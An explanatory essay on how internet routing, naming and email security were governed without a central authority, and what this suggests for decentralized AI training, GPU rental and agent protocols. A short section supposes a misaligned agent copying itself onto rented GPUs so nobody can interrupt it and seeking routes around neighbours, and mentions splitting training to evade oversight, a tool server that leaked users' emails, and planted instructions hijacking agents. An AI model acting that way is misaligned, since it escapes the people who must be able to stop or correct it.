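# What securing decentralized internet protocols teaches about governing leaderless AI infrastructure

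## What are leaderless protocols, and which AI systems resemble them?

A protocol is a set of shared rules by which computers exchange messages. Some protocols create leaderless systems, in which thousands of separate organizations run the machines and none of them owns or can direct the whole. Leaderlessness is a matter of degree, since somebody still writes the rules and some operators carry far more traffic than others. The internet's routing, naming and email services are the oldest large examples. For about forty years, their operators have had to cope with abuse, and with security improvements that arrived late or not at all, without any authority that could order a fix.

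Parts of the AI industry have recently become organized in a similar way. Companies and volunteers pool processors to train one model, and owners of spare hardware rent it to strangers. AI agents, programs that use a language model to take actions for a user, interact with tools and other agents that belong to someone else. In both the old and new systems, each component has its own operator, whether it is a network, mail server, processor, model or agent. The practical question is what everyone else can do when a component causes harm.

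### How routing, naming and email work

The internet is a collection of separately run networks, called autonomous systems, each identified by a number. Their operators include telephone companies, universities and cloud providers. The networks learn how to reach one another through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A network tells its neighbors which blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to, and each neighbor that accepts the announcement adds its own number to the recorded path and passes it on. A network that receives several routes to the same block picks one by its own preferences, and nobody draws a master map. BGP as designed did not test whether a network had the right to announce the addresses it announced. Murphy (2006), in *BGP Security Vulnerabilities Analysis*, counts this among the protocol's three fundamental weaknesses. Two neighbors can protect their link with a shared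 secret, which keeps outsiders from slipping messages in but doesn't stop a genuine neighbor from passing on a false route. A route hijack occurs when a network announces that it can deliver traffic for addresses it has no right to. The misdirected traffic may vanish or pass through a network whose operator reads or alters it.

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into a numeric address. In the early network, a single office kept all the names in one file, which every computer copied. By 1983 the file was so large, and especially changed so often, that it was nearly unmanageable, according to the Network Working Group's *Domain Names* (1983). DNS divided the names into parts, and Mockapetris (1987), in *Domain Concepts and Facilities*, expected responsibility for those parts to follow organizational boundaries. To find www.example.com, a program called a resolver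 asks a root server, which refers it to the servers for .com, which refer it to the server that holds the records for example.com. DNS is therefore a tree with one root, and in that respect the least leaderless of the three systems.

Forging a DNS answer took little effort. *Threat Analysis of the Domain Name System (DNS)* (Atkins and Austein, 2004) explains that DNS usually puts a whole question or a whole answer into one unsigned, unencrypted packet. An attacker who can see the question only has to deliver a false answer before the true one arrives. An attacker who cannot see it has to guess two 16-bit numbers, the question's identification number and the port from which the resolver sent it. There are about four billion combinations of the two, but the port was often fixed or predictable, which left at most 65,536 possibilities to guess from.

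Email servers deliver to one another through the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which dates from 1982. In *The sad state of SMTP encryption*, Valsorda describes how a company's server delivers a message to alice@example.com. The server looks up in DNS which machine accepts mail for example.com, connects to that machine, exchanges greetings and hands the message over, originally all in plain text. The sending server also states who sent the message, and SMTP by itself gave the receiving server no way to check. Servers would even forward mail for strangers. Wolf notes in *RFC 821 and security* that nobody disapproved of this at the time, because many computers were not constantly connected and needed others to forward their messages.

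All three systems took messages at face value for much the same reason. The internet grew out of a small, closed and mostly academic community. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) recounts that its members thought security both infeasible and undesirable, and quotes a passage saying that scholars "should not have to build walls as high as the sky". Openness also had practical advantages. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says that an official of DARPA, the US defense research agency that founded the network, credited decentralization with the flexibility the internet needed to grow. According to the same report, the internet went from just over 50 networks in late 1983 to more than 500 five years later, by which time the operators could no longer all have known one another.

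### The Morris worm

On the evening of November 2, 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. Spafford, in *The Internet Worm Incident*, calls it a worm, meaning a program that runs and spreads on its own, whereas a virus has to attach itself to another program. It got in through a debugging feature in sendmail, a common mail program, that accepted commands in place of a recipient's address, and through a directory service called fingerd, where overlong input overwrote part of the program's memory. The worm also guessed passwords from lists of common words, and some sites reported that it guessed more than half of theirs. It also read each machine's list of "trusted" logins, which let a user in from another computer without a password. This trust often ran both ways, so a captured machine held a list of other machines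 likely to let the worm in.

Once inside a machine, the worm compiled a 99-line starter program that connected back to the infecting machine to fetch the rest of the code. The transfer continued only if the starter first sent a secret number. The worm therefore checked credentials between its own copies, which the trusted logins did not do.

Researchers at Berkeley and MIT had captured the program by early the next morning, and Berkeley published a first set of countermeasures before 5 a.m. Many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, so the instructions were slow to reach them. By Friday evening, two days after the outbreak, most sites were clean. University experts did nearly all of the work, with a little help from government staff.

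There is little evidence for the figure of 6,000 infected computers that most accounts repeat. GAO traced it to an estimate that the worm had infected 10 percent of the machines at MIT, which somebody then applied to the internet's 60,000 computers. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly put the number between 1,000 and 3,000. No organization was responsible for counting infections or responding to them, and administrators who found the worm did not know whom to tell. GAO recommended that the White House science office set up an interagency group as a focal point for internet security. The office declined, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented, although agencies did create their own emergency response centers.

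The worm attacked computers and used the networks between them only to spread. Its traffic looked like any other traffic, so network operators could not filter it out. Whoever was in charge of the machines at each site had to repair them, and that was often a researcher who looked after them part-time.

### Abuse, slow upgrades and free riding

Three problems recur in the later history of routing, naming and email. The most obvious is abuse, in which someone uses a shared system to harm others on it, as happened with the worm.

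Slow security upgrades are harder to blame on anyone. In October 1988, Berkeley released a fix for a flaw in a file-transfer program. Over the next two months, intruders used the flaw to enter computers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and at Mitre, a research corporation. Mitre had fixed many machines but missed the one the intruders found. Livermore had fixed the machines that ran Berkeley's software, but the vendor of its other computers had not yet supplied a fix. Officials at one vendor told GAO that a single flaw could require about a dozen different patches, and that sending a patch to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars.

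Free riding means enjoying a shared protection while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose twenty households in an apartment building share a street door with a poor lock. A resident who props the door open saves a walk downstairs, but if a burglar gets in, the loss may well fall on a neighbor. Economists call a cost that falls on people who had no say in the decision an externality. A good lock would cost $1,000 and be worth $100 to each household, or $2,000 in total. But a household that buys the lock alone pays $1,000 for a benefit of $100, and every household does best if the others pay. The door may therefore keep its poor lock even though everyone would like a better one, which is a collective action problem. A residents' association with the power to bill its members can solve this problem, but the internet has no such association.

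People have even less incentive to be the first to adopt some network protections than to buy a lock, which works as soon as one person has it. Bucknall and colleagues point to security measures that bring each adopter almost no benefit until most others have adopted them too.

Leaderless systems can still repair serious failures. In 2008 a network in Pakistan announced a route to YouTube's addresses, and much of the world lost the site. *Finding order in a contentious Internet* (Sowell, 2015) treats the outage as a global externality that network operators noticed, traced to its origin and repaired in about three hours. Sowell argues that the repair, which looked spontaneous to outsiders, depended on rights and obligations that operators had worked out over years in their own institutions and that they enforce on each other. If that is right, having the same structure does not guarantee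 that a newer leaderless system will be repaired as quickly.

### AI systems with many owners

Training a large AI model has traditionally required thousands of GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, in one building with very fast connections between them. Newer methods let separate sites each train a full copy of the model on a share of the data and merge their changes from time to time. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that recent algorithms often cut the data sent between sites by a factor of 500, which may be enough for ordinary internet connections. The startup Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-1 over the internet with machines that synchronized only once every 38 minutes. Models trained this way have so far scored below conventionally trained models of similar size.

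Kryś and colleagues propose separate names for two arrangements that use these methods. In distributed training, one party coordinates machines in several distant places, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, many contributors bring their own machines and no central party coordinates the work. The distinction matters for governance because a decentralized run may have nobody a regulator can question or a court can order to stop, while a distributed run has one company behind it, however many buildings it uses.

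It is unclear how many runs meet the second definition. A network can lack a central owner and still depend on one server that merges everyone's changes, or on one organization that assigns the work and monitors the machines. Kryś and colleagues use INTELLECT-1 as their example of decentralized training, but they also wrote in mid-2025 that no training protocol was fully decentralized. At that point the label mostly described a goal, and the same doubt applies to later runs such as Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B. A control point is a place where one party, or a few, can admit, block or remove components. Control points make a system less leaderless than its developers may claim, but also easier to police.

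Rented GPUs raise a milder version of the problem. In an open rental market, owners rent out GPUs by the hour, and customers run whatever they like on them. Each owner sees only the work on its own machines. Kryś and colleagues describe how a customer might exploit this by splitting a large training run among several cloud providers, so that no piece is large enough to trigger government oversight. The providers might detect this from the volume of data moving between the pieces, but only if they shared information with each other.

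The third group is AI agents, which reach tools, users and other agents through sets of message rules called agent protocols. Anthropic released the most widely used one, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024, mainly to connect agents to tools. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to one another. MCP closely resembles the early internet because anyone can write a tool server (a small program that offers tools to agents), anyone's agent can connect to it, and each newcomer makes the protocol more valuable to the rest. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers about fifteen months after its launch, and the internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of computers. But MCP's rules are more tightly controlled than the internet's were. Two lead maintainers, appointed for life, have final authority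 over the protocol, though they have no power over what other people build with it.

### Misuse, misalignment and containment

A component can do harm for two different reasons. The first is misuse, in which the person directing the component wants the harm. An early example among agents was an unofficial tool server for the email service Postmark. It worked properly through 15 versions, and users came to trust it. Then, Bucknall and colleagues report, a hidden change made it send copies of their emails to an outside server. The person directing a component may not own it. The computers that spread the Morris worm belonged to universities and laboratories that did not want to spread it, and an attacker can likewise take over someone else's agent by planting instructions in text the agent reads.

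A misaligned component is an AI model or agent that pursues aims neither its developer nor its user intended. Suppose a firm tells an agent to keep an online service running, and the agent copies itself onto rented GPUs so that nobody can interrupt the task. There may be no culprit to fine or ban, and the firm might willingly help stop the agent once it noticed.

Unintended harm has long been a problem on the internet, where faulty and misconfigured routers have caused widespread disruption, as Murphy observes. A capable AI agent might look for a way around its neighbors when they start to ignore it, which a faulty router does not do.

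Containing a harmful component means detecting, refusing, limiting or removing it. The response to the worm included all four. Administrators detected it when repeated infections slowed their machines, and sites that disconnected refused all contact with it. Berkeley's early advice was to rename the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a running program. This limited the worm because its starter program could no longer compile on a new machine. Removal came last and required each site's cooperation, because only the people who run a machine can clean it or switch it off. Everyone else can at most stop communicating with the machine, which works only to the extent that others do the same.

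## How did internet routing gain a check against false routes?

In 2008, a false route spread around the world before operators ended the YouTube outage it caused. Since 2011, operators have been adding a check that lets a router refuse such a route when it arrives. The check addresses only part of the problem, and thousands of networks still do not use it, but it has sharply reduced how far many false routes spread.

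### How a hijack works

An address in IPv4, the internet's older address format, is 32 binary digits, or bits, usually written as four numbers between 0 and 255. Networks announce addresses in blocks called prefixes. The prefix 205.251.192.0/23 covers every address whose first 23 bits match those of 205.251.192.0. The other nine bits can vary, so the block holds 512 addresses, from 205.251.192.0 to 205.251.193.255. A /24 prefix fixes one more bit and holds 256 addresses.

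Routers often know two routes to the same address, one for a large block and one for a smaller block inside it. They always follow the route for the smaller block, even if its path is longer. A company can use this rule to direct traffic for part of its address space to a different site, and a hijacker can use it to take traffic from a network that is still announcing its own route.

On April 24, 2018, Amazon's network, autonomous system (AS) 16509, was announcing four /23 blocks that held servers for its DNS service. Siddiqui's *What Happened?* dates the first false announcement to 11:05:41 UTC. It came from AS10297, the network of eNet, an internet provider in Columbus, Ohio. eNet announced five /24 blocks inside Amazon's four. Two of them, 205.251.192.0/24 and 205.251.193.0/24, together covered all of Amazon's 205.251.192.0/23, so any router that received both sets of routes sent traffic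 for those 512 addresses to eNet.

eNet had connections at two exchange points, in Ashburn and Chicago, where many networks meet to swap traffic. According to the monitoring company ThousandEyes, two of the providers it reached there, Hurricane Electric and TDS Telecom, passed the false routes on. They did not reach everyone. Cloudflare's *BGP leaks and crypto currencies* reports that the company's public DNS resolver picked up the false routes in eleven cities, among them Chicago and Sydney, and worked normally everywhere else.

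The false routes led to a fake DNS server that answered queries only for myetherwallet.com, where people managed holdings of the cryptocurrency Ether. It ignored all other queries, so other sites that relied on Amazon's DNS service appeared to be down. Users who typed the wallet's correct name got the address of a server in Russia. According to Internet Society's *Another BGP Hijacking Event Highlights the Importance of MANRS and Routing Security*, users saw a warning, many clicked through it without reading, and the server emptied their wallets. The diversion lasted about two hours, according to Virus Bulletin's *$150k in cryptocurrency stolen through combined BGP-DNS hijack* (2018). Nothing was wrong with Amazon's own servers or announcements, and Amazon could not make other networks stop accepting eNet's false routes.

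### Signing and checking the origin

Five regional registries already kept records of who held which addresses: ARIN in North America, RIPE NCC in Europe and the Middle East, APNIC in the Asia-Pacific region, LACNIC in Latin America and AFRINIC in Africa. In 2006 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, began work on what became the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a way for computers to verify those records. The registries issued the first certificates in 2011, and the IETF published the standard in 2012.

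RPKI uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a document, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. The chain of signatures starts with the registries. Networks that check routes install the registries' public keys in advance. A registry signs a certificate stating that an organization, identified by its public key, holds certain addresses. That organization then signs a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), which names the autonomous system allowed to originate a prefix and the most specific announcement it may make.

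An address holder can run its own signing system or leave the job to its registry. Most holders rely on the registries at least to distribute their records. Müller-Brus, Bruder and colleagues (2025) found in *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* that the five registries' servers distributed 91 percent of all prefix authorizations. The registries are therefore a control point in a system with few others.

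A network that uses the records downloads them regularly, verifies their signatures and gives its routers the resulting list. The routers then compare each announcement with the list, a check called Route Origin Validation (ROV). Suppose Amazon had signed a ROA that let AS16509 originate 205.251.192.0/23 and nothing more specific. A router using ROV would have sorted announcements as follows.

| Announced prefix | Origin | Result |
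|---|---|---|
| 205.251.192.0/23 | AS16509 | Valid |
| 205.251.192.0/24 | AS10297 | Invalid, because the origin is wrong and the prefix too specific |
| 205.251.192.0/24 | AS16509 | Invalid, because the prefix is too specific |
| A block that no ROA covers | Any | Not found, so the router accepts it |

If Hurricane Electric and TDS Telecom had been checking routes during the hijack, they would have found eNet's five routes invalid and dropped them. The false routes would have reached only those neighbors of eNet that did not check, and Cloudflare's resolver in Sydney would probably never have received them. But a network that checks still depends on the networks that carry its traffic onward. It may drop the false /24 and keep Amazon's /23, but then hand its traffic to a neighbor that accepted the /24, and the traffic still ends up with the hijacker.

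Networks could adopt the check gradually because routers still accept routes that have no ROA, as the last row of the table shows. If routers had refused all such routes in 2011, the first network to turn on the check would have cut itself off from almost the whole internet. The same rule limits the damage when a ROA expires. Müller-Brus and colleagues note that the route usually returns to "not found" and keeps working, except in some cases where a second ROA names a different network for the same addresses.

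### How far signing and checking have spread

ROAs are public, so signing is fairly easy to count. Madory's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024) reported that more than half of IPv4 routes had a valid ROA for the first time in May 2024. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) put the share at 60.3 percent by February 2026. No ROA covered 37.7 percent of routes, and 2.0 percent conflicted with a ROA (invalid).

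The most recent large count, IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026), found that 70.3 percent of routes were valid in late September 2026, up from 54.0 percent a year before. Much of the increase came from China. IPinfo's figure apparently includes routes in IPv6, the newer address format, where signing is more common, so it does not continue the IPv4 series exactly. For IPv4 alone, Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) cites a July count of 65.6 percent. RIPE's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026), compiled from a router in Japan on October 17, found valid ROAs for only 55 percent of IPv4 prefixes. It is unclear why this share is lower than the others.

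Adoption is higher when measured by traffic and lower when measured by organization, because networks vary so much in size. When half of routes had ROAs in 2024, about 70 percent of the traffic Madory examined was going to signed addresses, since large content companies had signed early. Gouda, Fontugne and Testart (2025), in *ru-RPKI-ready*, found that 49.3 percent of organizations holding addresses directly from a registry had issued at least one ROA by early 2025. They also calculated that action by just ten organizations could raise IPv4 coverage by 7 percent.

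Checking is harder to measure, because a router's filters are private and researchers have to infer them from which invalid routes get through. In February 2026, APNIC found checking at 26.6 percent of the points it measured. *Beyond origin validation* (Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 28,000 networks in which 36.2 percent did no checking and 12.3 percent had full protection. Many of the rest may check routes from only some neighbors. The US carrier Zayo, for example, started rejecting invalid routes from its large peers in 2022 but kept accepting them from its customers until April 2024.

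These percentages give a village provider the same weight as an international carrier, though carriers have far more effect on how a route spreads. The largest carriers pay no other network to deliver their traffic, and after Zayo's change, Madory knew of only one of them that still accepted invalid routes. The Dutch domain registry SIDN concludes in *Adoption of RPKI/ROV security protocol progressing very quickly* that checking by small networks has become less important because the carriers they connect through already block the false routes.

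A more direct test is to measure how far invalid routes spread. Researchers collect routing tables from several hundred networks that volunteer them. IPinfo found that the typical valid route appeared at 596 of these networks and the typical invalid route at two. This comparison probably exaggerates the check's effect, since some invalid routes are internal ones that were never meant to spread. Madory left out routes with fewer than ten sightings for that reason, and estimated in 2022 that failing the check cut a route's reach by between half and two thirds. Over the next two years, the average reach of invalid routes fell by another 24 percent.

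The clearest evidence comes from an attack on the check. In January 2024 an intruder used the leaked password "ripeadmin" to log into the RIPE NCC account of Orange España, a Spanish telephone company, and changed its RPKI records, which made many of its genuine routes invalid. The visibility of at least one route fell to less than 20 percent of the vantage points. Because the route and the company were the same before and after, little besides the check can explain the drop. The attack also showed that anyone who gets into a registry account can now take a network largely offline.

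APNIC attributes the lag in checking to risk. Signing a ROA takes little work and rarely breaks anything, but a network that starts dropping invalid routes may cut off customers whose records contain mistakes. Such mistakes are common, and by early 2026 the leading cause of invalid IPv4 routes was a ROA that named a different network from the one announcing the route.

### What the origin check misses

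ROV checks only the prefix and the last network number on the path, which is the supposed origin of the route. That number is just text in a message, so an attacker can copy it. On August 17, 2022, an attacker using AS209243, the network of a UK hosting company, announced the Amazon prefix 44.235.216.0/24 with a false path that began at Amazon's AS14618 and passed through AS209243. Amazon's ROA permitted that origin and allowed announcements as specific as /24, so routers that checked found the route valid. Amazon itself was announcing a much larger /11 block, but routers chose the forged /24 because they prefer more specific routes. According to Ipregistry, the attacker took about $235,000 from users of Celer Bridge, a cryptocurrency service, in two and a half hours.

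A route leak passes the check without any forgery. Suppose a company buys internet access from two large providers and mistakenly tells each that it can reach everything the other can. Traffic between the two providers may then flow through the company's much smaller connection. ROV accepts all the leaked routes because their origins are correct. In LACNIC's *A Brief History of the Internet's Biggest BGP Incidents*, "leak" generally suggests an accident and "hijack" suggests malice, but some incidents involve both, and experts disagree about where to draw the line.

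Other failures involve no false claim about addresses or paths. On May 20, 2025, a network in the Asia-Pacific region sent out a route with a corrupted optional field. Some routers discarded the field and others passed it along, but Arista routers reset their connections. Servillo and colleagues count more than 150,000 routing updates within ten seconds, and networks including Starlink and Disney lost connections. They also describe how an attacker could flood routers by splitting one large IPv6 block into as many as 524,288 routes, more than twice the roughly 219,000 in the whole IPv6 table. Networks can limit how many routes they accept from each neighbor, but nobody farther away can verify that they have done so. Servillo and colleagues expect attackers to turn to these methods as ordinary hijacks become less rewarding, but admit they may be overstating the risk, because nearly every such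 incident could also be an accident.

### Two ways to check the path

To guard against forged paths, BGPsec, which the IETF published in 2017, has each network sign the path so far, together with the number of the neighbor it is sending the route to. The receiver can then confirm that each network on the list passed the route on. This would have exposed the 2022 forgery, because the attacker had no key to sign for Amazon. It would not have stopped leaks, because a leaked route has in fact traveled the path it lists.

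BGPsec works in software, but hardly any network uses it. Servillo and colleagues explain that a single network on the path without BGPsec strips out the signatures, which makes partial adoption nearly worthless. If half of all networks, chosen at random, adopted it, a path through four networks would have one chance in sixteen of arriving fully signed. If a tenth adopted it, the chance would be one in 10,000. Early adopters would have paid for equipment and staff time and received almost nothing in return. The computation would also have strained routers in 2011. Today's routers can handle it, and the larger burden is managing keys and records, which is hardest for small networks.

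Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) requires less of each network. Each network adds one more signed record to RPKI, listing its providers (the networks it pays to connect it to the rest of the internet). In *ASPA*, Zhang and Herdes compare a normal route to a mountain. The route climbs from customer to provider, may cross one link between peers (networks that exchange traffic as equals), and then descends from provider to customer. A leaked route has a valley, because it comes down to a customer and goes back up to another provider.

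To check a path, a router looks up whether one network in each neighboring pair has listed the other as a provider. A record may confirm this, rule it out, or be missing. Before a route arrives from a customer or peer, it should have passed only from customers to their providers, so it is invalid if a record rules out any step. A route that arrives from a provider may first pass from customers to providers and then from providers to customers. The router works inward from both ends of the path to test whether these two parts can meet. If records are missing, the result may be "unknown", and the router does not reject the route.

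APNIC (2026) gives an example of a leak. AS2 is a customer of both AS1 and AS3. AS1 has published a record that names AS5 as its only provider. AS2 learns AS1's route to 192.0.2.0/24 and mistakenly passes it up to AS3. AS3 checks the route's path against AS1's record, which does not list AS2 as a provider, and drops the route. Only AS1 and AS3 had to take part in the check. AS2, which made the mistake, needed no new software.

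ASPA would also have made the 2022 forgery harder. If AS14618 had published a list of its providers that omitted AS209243, a checking router that received the forged route from a customer or peer would have rejected it. APNIC points out that the attacker could insert one of the real providers into the path, but only if that provider had not published a list that exposed the forgery, and the longer path would attract less traffic. Path length doesn't matter, however, when the forged prefix is more specific than the real one, as it was in 2022, because routers always prefer the more specific prefix. ASPA therefore works best alongside ROAs that permit nothing more specific than what the network announces. Zhang and Herdes describe another case that ASPA cannot catch, in which a provider deceives its own customer by inventing a link to a peer.

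The number of networks with ASPA records rose from 87 to 556 during 2025, according to Job Snijders's annual review (APNIC, 2026). The review put the share at about 0.5 percent of all networks early in 2026. By late July, 2,229 of 87,892 networks had records, or 2.5 percent. Zhang (2026), in *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them*, counted 4,136 on November 16, which would be about 4.7 percent of all networks at the July total.

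Zhang warns that such counts mix records of very different value. Seventy of the records state that a network has no providers. Of these, 53 belong to networks that appear on no current path, while seven belong to large carriers, each of which appears on paths to about four fifths of all prefixes. Important records are also missing. Hurricane Electric, which passed on the false routes in 2018, has published no record, though 621 networks name it as a provider. It does use other networks' records to decide which routes to accept, according to NANOG's *Hurricane Electric now supports ASPA for route filtering*.

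Few other networks check ASPA records so far. The IETF's rules for checking them were still a draft in November 2026, and in July APNIC described the amount of checking on the public internet as low. The network at RIPE's meetings is an exception. *ASPA* (Bruijnzeels, 2026) presents router settings for that network that reject a route if it fails either the ROA or the ASPA check and accept a route that has no records.

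With so little live checking, the evidence for ASPA comes mostly from simulations. *Securing BGP ASAP* found that partial adoption of ASPA gave much better protection than ROV alone or BGPsec, even without the largest carriers. Servillo and colleagues cite an analysis in which adoption by well-placed networks cut the number of networks affected by leaks by up to 96 percent, but this best case depends on which networks adopt ASPA.

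Servillo and colleagues conclude from this history that "Deployable beats optimal, consistently." Three earlier designs, S-BGP, soBGP and psBGP, were meant to provide stronger guarantees than anything in wide use today, but operators adopted none of them. ROAs spread because an address holder that signs one gains protection at every network that already checks, and a network that checks can refuse false routes to every block that someone has signed. Neither has to wait for the networks in between to act. BGPsec could not offer its first users this benefit, because their neighbors would have removed the signatures.

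## Why would a network pay for protection that mostly helps others?

A network that signs its routes protects itself against false routes, at least when they reach a network that checks the signatures. Other protections do almost nothing for the network that adopts them, and the clearest example is a filter that stops computers inside a network from sending traffic under someone else's address. The attacks it prevents mostly hit other networks, and about a quarter of the networks that volunteers test still lack it.

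### The adoption game

Suppose 21 networks each decide whether to adopt a protection. Adopting it costs a network 10 (c) and brings a benefit of 2 to that network (b) and 1 to each of the other 20 (e).

If every network adopts, each receives 20 from the others and 2 from its own protection, and pays 10, for a net gain of 12. If none adopts, each gets 0, so all of them prefer universal adoption. But a network that adopts alone loses 8, and if the other 20 have adopted, a network gets 20 by staying out and 12 by joining. Staying out is better by 8 in both cases because a network's own decision changes its payoff only by b − c. No network therefore adopts first, and if one did, the others would not follow.

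Outside pressure can change the choice. The table leaves out whatever a network receives from other adopters, since it gets that either way.

| Pressure on the network | Payoff if it adopts | Payoff if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | −8 | 0 |
| A subsidy of 9 for adopters | +1 | 0 |
| A customer worth 15 who leaves unless it adopts | −8 | −15 |
| Large neighbors who refuse its traffic unless it adopts, which would cost it 30 | −8 | −30 |

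A charge of 9 on every network would fund the subsidy and still leave each with 12, but somebody would need the power to collect the money. Customer demand works only if customers can tell which networks have adopted the protection. Neighboring networks that refuse traffic may lose business, so each would prefer that others do the refusing.

As long as b stays at 2, the pressure has to be permanent. Some protections instead become more useful to their owner as others adopt them, and signing routes is closer to this case. If b were 1 for each other adopter, the first network would lose 10 by adopting. Once 11 had adopted, the twelfth would gain 1, and adoption would then spread without pressure.

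### Filtering forged source addresses

Every internet packet carries its sender's address, but the sending computer can fill in any address. Attackers use this to flood a victim with traffic. They send small requests under the victim's address to many servers that answer anyone, and the servers send much larger replies to the victim. The victim can do little to stop this and sees only the servers' addresses.

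The operator of the network where the forged packets start can stop them easily, because it knows which addresses its own computers use and can drop outgoing packets that carry any other source address. The IETF has recommended this since 2000, in Best Current Practice 38 (BCP 38).

A network gains almost nothing itself from filtering out forged packets, so b in the game is close to zero. Forged packets are such a small share of traffic that blocking them saves an operator hardly any bandwidth, according to *SAVing the Internet* (Lone, Korczyński and colleagues, 2020). Outsiders usually can't see whether a network filters, so it earns no reputation for doing so. The benefit to others is also small at first, because attackers can move to any network that does not filter. The operator also has to keep its lists of permitted addresses up to date. A carrier that makes a mistake may cut off a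 paying customer, such as one that sends traffic through one provider and announces its addresses through another.

The best measurements come from Spoofer, a project of CAIDA, an internet research center at the University of California San Diego. Volunteers run a program that sends packets with forged addresses to the project's servers. If the packets arrive, no network along the way has filtered them. CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing* shows that in the most recent twelve months, forged packets escaped from at least part of 202 of the 777 IPv4 networks that volunteers tested directly, or 26 percent. The share is 22 percent of 2,686 networks when the count includes tests from behind home and office routers that rewrite addresses, which often blocks forgeries as a side effect. For IPv6 it is 29 percent. The Internet Society (2013) published an estimate of about 25 percent from the same project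 in July 2013, so there is little sign of progress in thirteen years.

The volunteers who run the Spoofer test are not a random sample. Lone and colleagues point out that people who have never heard of the problem are unlikely to run it, which would make the true share higher. But an earlier study that paid people to run the test in 784 networks got similar results. Passing the test also doesn't show that a whole network is protected. *Martians Among Us* (2025) looked for packets whose source addresses are reserved for private use and should never cross the public internet. About 63 percent of the networks that carried such packets had recently passed a Spoofer test.

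Lone and colleagues also studied 334 internet providers that serve most of the market in 61 countries, and found filtering gaps at 250 of them. Larger providers left a greater share of their addresses unfiltered. Neither revenue nor subscription prices made a significant difference, so lack of money does not seem to be the main obstacle. Providers that had signed routes tended to filter more, perhaps because some operators care more about security than others do.

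### What happens when somebody tells the operators

An operator may not know that its network has a gap. To test whether telling operators was enough to get gaps fixed, Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, sent 1,877 private emails to networks that had failed the Spoofer test. Fixes did not increase after the batches of emails or decrease when the emails stopped in December 2018.

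Public lists seem to have done better. In April 2018 the project started posting the names of failing networks to operators' mailing lists every month, and fixes rose from 10.6 to 21.5 a month. This is only a before-and-after comparison. Brazil, where the national registry was training operators in the same practices, accounted for nearly a quarter of the fixes. But the share of failing networks that made a fix also rose in the United States, from 16 to 24 percent.

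Private emails may have worked for a different filter, which protects the network that installs it by blocking packets that arrive from outside with a source address from inside. When the emails stopped, fixes of this kind fell to one a month, although they later jumped again for reasons unrelated to the project. The numbers are small, but they fit the game. An operator who already gains more from the filter than it costs may only need to hear about the problem.

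The public lists have not gotten the most persistent networks to fix the problem. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026), which covers the United States and Canada, names 26 networks. The project first received forged packets from one of them, the large carrier Level 3, in March 2016 and was still receiving them ten years later. The report also lists six networks that appeared to have fixed the problem. One of these, ColoCrossing, had apparently fixed it by March 19 but sent forged packets again on March 20.

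Randomized trials give a cleaner test of private messages, and so far they have found no effect. *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators* (Lone, Frik and colleagues, 2022) tested several kinds of notice about source filtering, and none did better than sending nothing. *Understanding Route Origin Validation (ROV) Deployment in the Real World* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar trial for route checking. It covered 1,012 networks that had passed on routes that conflicted with signed records, randomly assigned to seven groups. One group received nothing, and the others received a plain notice, sometimes with an addition such as an appeal to authority, a reminder a month later or a translation into the operator's language.

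After 55 days, 11 of the 138 networks that received no message had started checking routes, compared with 15 of the 139 that received the plain notice. The share was lowest among networks told that about 35 percent of their peers already checked, at 5 of 136. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the groups were small enough that the trial could have missed a real effect. The results are consistent with the plain notice having any effect from reducing the share of networks that started checking by a third to nearly tripling it.

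Financial incentives have been tested only weakly. From 2014 to 2016, the US National Science Foundation encouraged universities applying for network grants to address source filtering in their proposals. Luckie and colleagues found no observable effect. Three of the 22 grants went to institutions that still let forged packets out in 2019, while none of the ten in a comparison group did. But applicants lost nothing by ignoring the suggestion, so the result is little evidence of how a real subsidy would work.

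Of the three kinds of pressure in the table, only refusal has a clear result behind it. Qin and colleagues describe an experiment by Cetin and colleagues on servers that attackers could use to amplify traffic. About 87 percent of the vulnerable networks placed in quarantine fixed the problem, even though they could easily let themselves out, compared with about half of those that received neither a notice nor quarantine. However, the party that imposed the quarantine already controlled the connection.

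### A voluntary club

In 2014 a group of network operators started Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), which the Internet Society hosts. Members that provide internet access promise to block false routes from their customers, register their own routes and publish contact details. MANRS only recommends that these members filter forged source addresses, but requires it of members that deliver content. By May 2024 the program for access providers covered 1,268 networks, about 1.7 percent of the total.

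*Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022) measured how well members kept two of the promises. About 95 percent of member networks had registered enough of their routes, and 83 percent fully met the rule on blocking customers' false routes. The second figure depends heavily on small networks. Among members with no more than two customer networks, 448 of 451 fully complied, but 347 of them carried no routes for anyone else and had nothing to block. Among members with 3 to 180 customers, 212 of 319 fully complied, and none of the 24 members with more than 180 did. In a November 2022 update, reported in APNIC's *Studying the conformance of MANRS members* (2023), 25 of 27 large members still fell short.

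Full compliance is a strict standard for a carrier with hundreds of customers. In the update, only 1.5 percent of the address space that passed through members was wrongly registered. Large members also did somewhat better than large outsiders. At most 1.1 percent of the routes that any large member passed on conflicted with signed records, while the share reached 6.4 percent among large outsiders. Members had signed 58 percent of their address space in May 2022, compared with 30 percent for everyone else.

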